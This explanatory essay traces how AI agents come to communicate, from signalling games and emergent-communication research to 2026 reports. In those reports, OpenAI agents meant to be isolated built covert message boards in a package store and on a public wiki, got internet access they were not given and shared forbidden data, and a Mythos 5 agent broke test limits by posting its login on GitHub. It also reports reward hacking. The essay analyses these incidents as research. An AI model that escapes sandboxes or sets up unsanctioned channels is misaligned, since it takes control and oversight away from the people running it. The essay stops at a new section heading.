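A post also has to be understood and believed. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could acquire a meaning if people had no earlier language in which to agree on one. He described games in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver chooses an act. Both win if the act suits the state and lose otherwise.

David Lewis's example of a signaling convention was the lantern signal of the American Revolution, one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well. With two states, two signals and two acts, the sender has four possible rules and so does the receiver. Only two of the 16 pairs of rules always lead to the right act. In both, the signals get their meaning from how the sender's and receiver's rules fit together.

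Lewis called such a code a convention. People follow it because they expect others to, and they would have followed a different one if others had. He also required that everyone know this, know that the others know it, and so on. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that this requirement is too strong. An isolated community might believe that its language was the only possible one, and its words would still be conventional. Burge's point seems to hold for agents too, since an agent that copies the format of earlier posts can take part in a convention without considering that another format would have worked.

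Agents that write in English already share most of a code, so they need new conventions mainly for things like how to label a question or where to leave a reply. Lewis's theory explains why such labels can be stable once agents use them. It also assumes that neither side could gain by misleading the other, which is true in a team whose agents share a reward.

### Cheap talk when interests differ

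Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify. How much they can convey depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If the sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each side, that neither side can improve on by changing its own rule alone. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, messages are worth no more than messages unrelated to the truth, known as babbling.

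Agents whose interests coincide can reveal everything they know to each other, but this isn't guaranteed. A writer gains nothing by posting carefully if readers ignore the board, and readers are right to ignore it if the posts are careless. A team with a shared reward can get stuck in this position.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied senders and receivers whose interests only partly align. They found that the sender divides the possible states into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true state is in. To apply their best-known special case to a message board, suppose an agent posts an idea that deserves some share of its readers' time, between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The readers want to give the idea exactly that share, but the agent always wants them to give it 0.1 more.

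An exact figure would not be believable, because if readers took the writer at its word, it would add 0.1 to every figure, and they would learn to subtract it. But the writer can still credibly report whether the idea deserves more or less than 0.3 of their time. Readers then give it 0.15 if the report is "less" and 0.65 if it is "more", the midpoints of the two ranges. The dividing line falls at 0.3 because the writer of an idea worth exactly that much would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two reports. A writer with a weaker idea prefers to say "less" and one with a stronger idea prefers to say "more", so neither gains by lying.

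The report can be finer when the writer's and readers' interests are closer. If the writer wants only 0.01 more than the readers do, up to seven ranges are possible. At 0.04 there can be four, and at 0.25 or above the writer can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version of this under further assumptions, including that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

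Agents that want the same discovery can still have partly conflicting interests about who should make sacrifices for it. On the July board, some agents recruited others for tests that could make the volunteers lose their own scores. A recruiter with its own score to protect has a reason to exaggerate how useful a test will be, so a volunteer that cares about its score should discount the claim. To know how much to discount it, the volunteer would need to know what the recruiter wants. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes this knowledge, but a volunteer can't get it from an unfamiliar name on a board.

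In the game that Yadav and colleagues designed, agents had separate rewards but did not compete. An agent could send a false value and lose nothing, because only the recipient was penalized. The sender had no reason to lie, but also no reason to make sure the value was correct.

Readers can rely less on a writer's motives when they can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, as two ends of a continuum. A post with code that anyone can run is close to verifiable disclosure. A bare claim that a method failed is closer to cheap talk, because a reader could check it only by repeating the work they hoped to avoid by reading the post.

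## How agents learn to communicate in multi-agent training

Lewis's theory of convention explains why a code lasts once everyone uses it, but not how agents arrive at one. Agents can develop a code in multi-agent training, where several agents act in the same task and each agent's actions affect the others' results. If signalling raises their scores, agents may start to signal even though nobody gave the signals meanings or told the agents to use them. Researchers call this emergent communication. Much of the early work used small neural networks that began with no language, and their difficulties help explain why language-model agents can start sharing findings so quickly.

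### How reward gives a signal a meaning

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. A sender sees where it is and makes one of two meaningless sounds, "ba" or "di". A receiver hears the sound and opens a door. Both score 1 if the prize is behind that door and 0 if it isn't.

At first the sender and receiver both choose at random. In one game the prize is on the left, the sender happens to say "ba", and the receiver happens to open the left door. Both score, so reinforcement learning makes the sender slightly more likely to say "ba" when the prize is on the left, and the receiver slightly more likely to open the left door after "ba". If "ba" is rewarded a few more times with the left door than with the right, it starts to mean "left".

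The table gives the success rate for some of the rules the two might follow.

| | Receiver ignores the sound | Receiver takes "ba" as left | Receiver takes "ba" as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender always says "ba" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sender says "ba" for left | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Sender says "ba" for right | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Success stays at 50% as long as the receiver ignores the sound or the sender always says "ba". So if they start in the top left corner, where both are true, neither can improve it by changing alone. The joint exploration problem is that they have to change together, and to matching codes.

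Agents in training change by degrees, so a formula is useful. Let x be the probability that the sender says "ba" when the prize is on the left, minus the probability that it says "ba" when the prize is on the right. Let y be the probability that the receiver opens the left door after "ba", minus the probability that it does so after "di". Then

chance of success = 1/2 + xy/2

If either x or y is zero, changing the other has no effect. But learning can start if both happen to be slightly above zero. If both are 0.1, for example, the success rate is 50.5%, and each agent can raise it by strengthening its own tendency. The agents learn only from wins and losses, however, and it would take roughly 40,000 games to distinguish 50.5% from 50% with reasonable confidence. A game this small is still easy to learn, but useful coincidences become rarer as the number of signals and situations grows.

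Learning is also harder if one situation is much more common than the other. If the prize is on the left 90% of the time, a receiver that always opens the left door succeeds that often. Suppose the sender says "di" in 80% of the games where the prize is on the right and in 20% of those where it is on the left. This signal is fairly informative, but after "di" the prize is still on the left 69% of the time, so the receiver does best to keep ignoring it. Listening helps only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to say "di" for right as for left. Agents that seldom need each other's help might therefore never learn to listen, even if a message would occasionally be useful.

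### RIAL, DIAL and the light bulb

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried two ways to help neural networks overcome this problem. In both, all the agents share one reward.

The first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as another action. Each agent's network estimates the reward that will follow from each possible action and message. The agent usually picks the options with the highest estimates, but occasionally picks at random to try something new. A sender learns whether a message helped only from the reward the team later receives.

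The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), passes the training signal through the channel. A neural network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would change its error. During training, DIAL connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input and lets messages take a range of values instead of just 0 or 1. The software can then calculate whether a slightly higher or lower message would have reduced the receiver's error, and adjust the sender accordingly. After training, the agents round their messages to 0 or 1. Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages towards two well-separated values, so rounding lost little information.

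A small game illustrates the difference between RIAL and DIAL. Each of two agents sees a random 0 or 1. The first sends a message, the second acts, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the combination of both numbers and the action. Until the agents have a code, every message earns the sender 0 on average, so RIAL gives no basis for favoring one message over another. DIAL's adjustments to the sender also depend on what the receiver saw and did, so they don't cancel out. DIAL still needs a receiver that responds at least slightly to messages, but a network with random starting values usually does.

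The main test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on, can switch it on or off, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The prisoners are all freed if the announcement is correct (a reward of 1) and all killed if it is wrong (a reward of −1). The bulb is a shared channel that holds a single bit, which only the next visitor can read.

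Three prisoners with six days could ignore the bulb and make the announcement on the last day, which would be right about 74% of the time. RIAL and DIAL both found the best possible strategy within 5,000 games. In DIAL's strategy, the bulb showed from the third day on whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. A first-time visitor who saw the signal for two knew that all three had now visited.

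With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible strategies. DIAL did best when all the prisoners used copies of one network, while RIAL with a separate network for each prisoner did no better than agents that had no bulb. Using one network helps because a change in how it signals applies to every prisoner at once, so they don't have to discover the same code independently, and copies of one language model have the same advantage.

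An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), shows that communication can begin abruptly. For about 3,500 games, agents with a working switch scored much like agents whose switch had been disabled. Then the agents with a working switch began to score higher than the others, and also higher than the strategy of announcing on the last day.

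*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) described CommNet. Like DIAL, CommNet passes the training signal through messages, but it keeps the messages continuous after training. In each round of communication, every agent receives the average of the other agents' internal states. Every agent also gets the full team reward, whatever it contributed.

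In one test of CommNet, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, with each agent knowing only its own number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 out of 1, against 0.59 for agents that couldn't communicate. That gap somewhat overstates the benefit of communication, because five agents pulling levers at random would average 0.67.

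In another test, up to ten cars crossed a junction, and each could see only the squares next to it. With the best type of network, cars collided in 1.6% of CommNet's simulations and 9.4% of simulations without communication. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the figures were 22.5% and 26.9%, a gap smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Most of the messages at the junction were close to zero, as if the cars were staying silent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest this is because each car hears only an average of the messages, so if all the cars "talked" at once, none could make out anything useful.

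### Testing whether agents use a channel

If agents score higher once they have a channel, they are probably using it. But a higher score doesn't show which messages matter or why, and researchers who study the messages directly can easily see communication where there is none.

The formula for the two doors shows how this can happen. In it, x measures positive signaling and y measures positive listening, Lowe and colleagues' two conditions for communication. Success depends on the product of x and y, so a perfectly informative sender achieves nothing if y is zero.

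Lowe and colleagues produced a case like this with two agents that exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Both agents could see a table of the rewards for each combination of actions. When the table stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate, because each could adapt to what the other usually did. When the researchers drew a new table for each round, an agent's messages began to predict its next action. They measured this with speaker consistency, the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. It was 0.202 in the smallest games.

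The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency was practically the same, at 0.198, although the messages could no longer be of use to anyone. This happened because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so whatever distinguished one action from another also showed up in the messages. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

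Researchers measured listening by holding the situation fixed, changing only the message, and comparing how likely the receiver was to take each action. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the larger ones, changing the message made almost no difference. The agents had little to gain from listening, because the payoff table already let them predict each other's actions about as well as the messages did.

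Some simpler tests can mislead. Removing the channel after training may lower the score even if the messages carried no information, because a network can fail on inputs unlike those it saw in training. Checking whether each message usually goes with a particular response can miss cases where the listener does use the messages. Suppose an agent always announces its move truthfully, and the best reply to a given move is one action in half of the games and another in the rest. The listener uses every announcement, but averaged over all the games, its actions look unrelated to them.

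*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead tests how well a separate program can predict an agent's actions from the messages that agent received. Accurate prediction only suggests that the agent is listening, since the sender and receiver may both be reacting to the same event. The evidence is stronger when listening develops along with success. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), the receiver's network gave more weight to messages as its success rate rose above the 50% that an agent without communication would achieve.

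### Codes that people cannot easily read

Agents may use a channel heavily and still mean something quite different from what an observer assumes. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) studied this with referential games in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. A sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, drawn from 463 kinds of object. The sender knew which was the target and could send the receiver one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both scored 1 if the receiver picked the target. After training, every pair of agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games.

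One type of sender used up to 58 symbols, while another used only two, which Lazaridou and colleagues thought roughly meant "living" and "non-living". This can't be the full explanation, because the receiver would have to guess whenever both photographs showed animals. A comparison such as "the brighter one" would need only two symbols and work for almost any pair.

The researchers knew that agents might rely on details of this kind, so in a second version they showed the sender and the receiver different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, for example, one might see a Chihuahua and the other a Boston terrier. The agents with two or three symbols still succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, so they must have learned something about the objects themselves.

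Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, examined when agents use separate symbols for separate properties, as people do when they say "green square". Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Both received the same reward, which depended on the questioner's final answer.

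In every version of the game, the agents got almost everything right in training, but their codes differed between versions. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It had 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs of replies, far more than it needed to give each object a separate code, and the other agent memorised these codes. Objects left out of training had no agreed code, and the agents succeeded on them only 25.6% of the time.

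Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, exactly enough for one symbol per property and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner encoded its whole task in the first symbol, and the answerer replied with pairs of symbols in which the second symbol had no meaning without the first.

The agents developed a code with separate words only when the researchers allowed four answer symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. Without memory, that agent could no longer spread a code over two replies, so each reply had to answer the current question. One symbol, for example, always meant blue when the question was about colour. The agents could now describe objects they had never seen, though with some mistakes.

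These codes are odd only from a human point of view, since the reward depended on correct answers and didn't favor codes that an outsider could follow. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) notes that robots in Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment also developed a language with little resemblance to a human one when they were free to interact.

### What changes when agents already share a language

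Lazaridou and colleagues tried to make their agents' messages readable to people by teaching the sender human words. The sender spent half its training playing the game as before and half learning to label photographs with their ordinary names. The agents still coordinated perfectly. The researchers then tested the sender on new pictures, most of which showed nothing it had learned to name, with people as the receivers. People picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair of pictures chose correctly.

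Language models take this much further, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text before any multi-agent training. If one agent writes "the prize is on the left", another will open the left door the first time it reads this. In the formula, x and y are close to 1 from the beginning, so the agents can skip the long period in which signalling and listening have to develop together. Language models also use words the same way when writing and reading. *Emergent Language* calls this symmetry, and agents that invent their own codes may lack it.

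Language-model agents therefore need only a place to write and a reason to write there. A milder form of the joint exploration problem remains, because posting and looking are each useless without the other. Suppose each agent posts in 1% of its runs and looks for posts in 1%. For a given writer and reader, both happen in only one of every 10,000 attempts. But if 1,000 agents can reach the same place, about ten will post and about ten will look. If the posts stay there for a while, an agent is quite likely to find one.

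Reinforcement learning can then strengthen reading and posting at different rates. An agent that finds something useful by reading scores higher, so training makes reading more likely. If agents are rewarded separately, posting may not raise the writer's own score, so training could produce agents that often read and seldom post. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) found that adding the partner's reward to an agent's own greatly increased the agents' success in small networks, which also suggests that the reward matters.

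### Training teams of language models

Developers can train agents to write better messages without scoring the messages themselves. In the experiments by Kottur and colleagues, every question and answer in a game received the same final reward, so training made every message in a successful game more likely. Likewise, when developers reward a language model for the outcome of a task, training also strengthens the messages it wrote along the way. This resembles RIAL more than DIAL, because the agents exchange words, and a training signal cannot pass through a choice of words as it does through DIAL's continuous messages.

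Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and considers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 the clearest public example of a model trained to coordinate others. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator agent can split a task into parts, create sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and use what they send back.

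Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training software treats their results like any other outside information. Moonshot chose this arrangement because a shared outcome doesn't reliably show how well each agent did. The final answer can be right even if one sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even if most did well.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

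reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (score on the whole task)

Moonshot added the first part because orchestrators tended to do everything themselves. That part alone would encourage reward hacking, since an orchestrator could create many sub-agents with nothing sensible to do. The second part counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the score on the whole task counts.

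The training also limits how many steps a task may take, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the group counts as 31 steps rather than 53. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps would lower the count to 16, while adding sub-agents for the shorter jobs would not lower it. The training tasks did not include instructions to work in parallel, but many were too large for one agent to finish within the limit.

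None of the three parts of the reward scores what a message says. Training can still improve the instructions the orchestrator writes, because clearer ones probably lead to better results. The sub-agents don't change during training, so it cannot improve their reports.

Keeping the sub-agents fixed also prevents the orchestrator from developing a private code with them, though the report doesn't discuss this. The sub-agents never learn to read such a code, so the orchestrator has to write messages they already understand, which in practice means more or less ordinary language. If both sides were learning, their messages could in principle drift towards a code that only they understood, as in Kottur and colleagues' game.

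On tasks that required a wide search for information, Agent Swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of required items found with the share of answers that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The speedup comes from working in parallel. The higher F1 score may partly reflect additional computation, since the comparison was with one agent rather than several isolated ones.

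Outside measurements suggest that a model can run many agents at once without coordinating them well. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A large team saves little time if its members wait for each other or repeat the same work.

Later systems also concentrate on the orchestrator. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) keeps the other agents fixed and rewards the orchestrator for good results, low cost and plans that the others can carry out. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) comes closer to training the messages themselves. Its orchestrator decides what goal, background information, tools and budget to give each sub-agent. It is trained on the feedback each sub-agent gives when it finishes, as well as on the final reward, so it can learn that it left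 something out of one set of instructions even if the task as a whole succeeded.

### Credit for a single message

If ten agents each post one message and the team succeeds, a shared reward strengthens all ten messages, including a false one that everybody ignored. Over enough runs, the effect of rewarding useless messages should average out, but this takes longer as teams grow and exchange more messages.

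One remedy is to divide the reward among the agents according to what each contributed. Zhang's survey includes a method based on Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. For example, if agent A would score 0.4 alone, agent B would score 0.2 alone, and the two would score 1 together, then A adds 0.4 when it joins first and 0.8 when it joins second. A's share is the average, 0.6, and B's is 0.4. Each agent still gets a single figure for everything it did, so its good and bad messages receive the same credit.

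To judge how much one message contributed to the reward, developers can compare the reward with what it would have been without that message. This is much like Lowe and colleagues' test for listening, except that it measures the change in the reward rather than in the receiver's action. Testing every message from a team that exchanged 50 would take at least 50 more runs, and probably several times that, because language-model agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. *COLLATOR* (2026) applies the idea to the orchestrator's plan instead. It changes one entry in the plan, runs both versions, and uses the difference in reward to judge that entry.

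Few researchers have done this for messages. Zhang surveyed 84 works and could identify where the credit goes in 48 of them. It goes to whole agents in 23 and to messages in only two. Only one of those two compares the outcome with what would have happened if the message had been different. Zhang chose and labelled the works by hand and stopped in early May 2026, so these counts don't show how common each approach is across the field. But they suggest that most teams of agents learn what to write to one another as a by-product of learning to finish tasks.

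The published research also deals more with giving instructions than with sharing findings among equals. In Zhang's collection, 31 works use a central or hierarchical controller and only four use a swarm. An orchestrator that learns to delegate well hasn't necessarily learned to leave findings where unfamiliar agents can find them. Companies may train for this without publishing the details. When Zhang wrote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it used reinforcement learning to teach its coding agents to coordinate. OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains models with its collaboration tool.

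## How agents that were meant to be isolated made their own channels

OpenAI enables its collaboration tool in only a fraction of runs. In May and June 2026, it began training several research models with reinforcement learning that it did not plan to release. One of them became the internal research model, which produced most of the activity on the July board. Many of the training tasks allowed neither internet access nor contact with other agents, but agents working on them began leaving each other notes in a shared package store.

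### The first notes

OpenAI traces the start to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet. The task pointed to several Google Drive documents that the agent could not open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. After reasoning about it for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package store. It failed but happened to leave a file there. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, gives the date as 7 May, citing another outlet's report of a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's written account came out almost three weeks after that article and is probably more accurate.

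The agent had no reader in mind, so the file was a trace and not a message. The first known message came on 12 May, in another training run, from an agent that needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the database file and might see a note in the store, so it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It seems to have expected little, since it had raised the idea of asking in its chain of thought and added "but likely no".

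On 13 May, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file and, having some internet access, searched public websites for it. On the same day, other agents exploring the store began to find notes that asked for information or files. They added their own, and over time the notes became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login so that they could install software. The login also let them write files, so they could start the board without breaking into anything.

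It is unclear whether anyone answered the first request. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covers the same conference talk, reports that agents found the files and responded, but OpenAI's written chronology doesn't mention a reply to the note of 12 May.

By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to get internet access that OpenAI had not given them. A month later, agents taking a security evaluation used the board too. For METR's investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the transcript of one such agent from 26 June. It came across the board and remarked that agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. In May, two agents had needed the same missing file, so a single upload could have helped both, but by late June agents were helping others with different tasks. According to Nextgov,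 some also assigned work to each other or left scripts so that another agent could continue where they had stopped.

### Messages return after the store is wiped

The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating through the new store, and that evening one of them started what became the July board.

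The agent that started the messaging did not know about the channel already in use. According to Wijk and colleagues, it was stuck on its task when it noticed many other agents installing software from the same store. It realised that some of them might have the same task or a similar one, and left a request for help. When others began to post, it thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and apparently didn't realise that its own note had prompted them.

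Agents therefore seem to have started at least two channels independently within about a day of the restart. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to make several kinds of improvised board since at least May. Replacing the store removed the messages but did not change the model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

### A public wiki and a test in Britain

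At about the same time, other agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were trying to write to a public website. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by such agents, most of them on DSEWiki, a German-language site that had seen little use in recent years. The agents were looking up answers to questions on the web over several rounds. They could apparently read websites but were not supposed to write to them.

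Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that researchers first saw agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day before the note about the missing protein file. Agents first succeeded in writing to DSEWiki on 24 May and began to coordinate on a large scale on 16 June. Agents that got a question early sometimes posted an answer, which later agents with the same question used. When a human moderator began deleting pages, some agents made backup copies.

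About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, and many of the agents used names that referred to OpenAI. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was probably running these agents internally, but that the agents were probably a different group from those that used the package store. The researchers could see only what the agents left on the public site, so they could not tell whether the agents were in training or in an evaluation. OpenAI said it had not seen the study before publication and could not yet respond to its findings.

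If the two groups were separate, the near match in dates suggests that the habit did not spread from one stray file in one store. The agents may have shared something in their training, or OpenAI may have changed something that affected both groups in May. But the agents may have tried to edit a wiki for some reason other than communicating, and we can't tell without their reasoning from 11 May.

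The clearest case involving another developer's model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a security challenge in July. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, across 10 of the runs. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

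One of the behaviours was communication between runs. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own GitHub login so that other agents taking the test could find it. These agents could write in more places than agents confined to a package store, but AISI had not set up GitHub as a way for them to communicate. The messages meet all three tests for communication because they were intended for other agents, which read them and acted on them.

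This is one episode from a small set of runs at AISI, not Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised boards, but they link to AISI's report, so their remark doesn't add a second case.

Later tests by OpenAI examined whether agents could communicate more than whether they would choose to. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that agents in separate sandboxes exchanged information when OpenAI asked them to, although in most of the tests OpenAI pointed them to a channel or supplied a protocol.

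### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the improvised channels to generalisation, meaning that a model applies what it learned in one setting to another. It says that in runs where agents are allowed to work together, collaborating often helps them complete the task, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely.

The habit would then have to carry over to runs without the collaboration tool. OpenAI searched old training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had communicated through whatever else was available. These often began when an agent found a note that another had left as a memory aid or to test a system. The writer of the 12 May note, by contrast, intended from the start for another agent to read it.

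OpenAI also says that training then reinforced the behaviour, which would have made the idea of using the package store as a board more obvious to agents in the July evaluation. In one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The serious cases were presumably still uncommon, because OpenAI plotted them on an expanded scale.

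OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together, and its records show agents without the tool communicating anyway, but it hasn't shown that the training caused the communication. OpenAI describes the link as a belief in both its technical report and its public summary. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model.

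The two settings also differ. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to the version of the tool that outside developers can use, lists actions for creating a sub-agent with a task and for messaging an existing agent. It recommends a default of three sub-agents active at a time. If the training version is similar, an agent using it knows who will receive a message and that they are working on the same job. An agent leaving a note in a package store doesn't know who will read it or whether they are working on the same job. Anything that carried over would have to be a fairly general idea, such as that other agents are often worth asking.

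The flat overall rate is also consistent with two explanations. The agents may have already learned the habit in team training before the measured run began, or capable models may occasionally think of asking for help without any special training. The agent that wrote the note on 12 May needed only to infer that someone else might have the file, and Mythos 5 may have reasoned similarly in AISI's tests. Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5 to coordinate, in which case the same generalisation from team training could explain both models' behaviour, but AISI's report doesn't settle this.

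### Reward for using the board

A more direct explanation is that agents used the board in training and scored higher when they did. The internal research model trained while the board existed. If an agent found an answer there and passed its task, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the steps that led to the answer, including looking in the store.

OpenAI found the same process in related behaviour. When a tool was missing or broken, agents increasingly explored the rest of the sandbox for alternatives, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to create a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent found an unauthorised way to change the time and received a positive reward. An agent that explores its sandbox like this is more likely to come across a store of notes.

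Reward for using the board cannot explain how the board began, because no board existed on 12 May. Agents might have been rewarded for using some other channel earlier, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. Reward could more plausibly explain the sharp rise in serious cases that followed and how quickly messaging resumed in July. But if it did, agents should also have communicated more often overall as training went on, which didn't happen in the run OpenAI measured.

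Reward also explains posting less well than reading. If each agent is rewarded separately, this kind of training alone should produce many agents that read and few that post, unless posting helped agents get useful replies.

OpenAI could test part of this with records it already has. For each training task, it could compare the scores of runs that used an improvised channel with those of runs that didn't. If the runs that used a channel scored no higher, reward is unlikely to have strengthened the behaviour much. A raw comparison could mislead because agents that ask for help tend to be stuck, so the comparison should start from points where two agents had made similar progress.

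### Impossible tasks and persistence

The agents of 8 May, 12 May and 8 July all started looking for other options because they couldn't complete their tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the July evaluation. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. That makes a never-solved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

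(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A better model might solve some of the 198 tasks that were never solved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of all the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. This is more than the 22% that were never solved, perhaps because models sometimes get a correct answer by another route.

Time also accounts for some of the difference. An agent stops when it solves its task, but one with an impossible task can keep exploring until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to find and use the board. So even if difficulty didn't make agents more likely to seek help, those with unsolved tasks would still have had more chances to notice the board.

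The content of the tasks also led agents to the package store. In ExploitGym, agents must find weaknesses in existing software, so it is natural for them to look for other versions of it, and the package store is an obvious place to check. An equally impossible task in another field, such as geometry, might have led fewer agents there.

Impossible tasks explain why agents look for other options better than they explain why agents turn to each other. The agent of 8 May looked for an internet connection and didn't ask anyone for help. Most agents with never-solved tasks probably never used the July board. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. If 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had one of the 198 never-solved tasks, well over three times as many as used the board.

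Agents also communicate when their tasks can be done. Those on DSEWiki exchanged answers to questions, at least some of which they could evidently answer. AISI found a similar pattern in its tests, which covered unsanctioned actions more broadly. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to mistakenly believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI therefore treats near-impossible tasks as only part of the cause.

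### Imitation

Agents that see messages in a store may write their own. A language model can pick up a format from a few examples, and an agent can easily see what to do from a directory full of questions and answers. Agents that found notes in May soon added more, and those that found the July board quickly worked out how to post. Imitation therefore probably explains much of the growth.

Imitation doesn't explain how a channel starts, because some agent has to write the first message. The agent that wrote on 12 May apparently had nothing to copy, and the one that started the July board didn't know about the channel already in use. The wipe on 6 July was a crude test of imitation because it removed the messages agents could have copied. The behaviour returned within two days, though it might have returned more slowly if the model had never trained alongside a board.

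With so many agents running at once, even a very weak tendency to write first can be enough. If one agent in 10,000 leaves a request for help without having seen another message, and 20,000 agents are running, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

Once one agent has sent a message, others can imitate it, so it matters little that OpenAI found improvised communication only in rare cases during training. This also means that the cause of the first message may differ from the reason hundreds of agents joined in.

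### An experiment to separate the explanations

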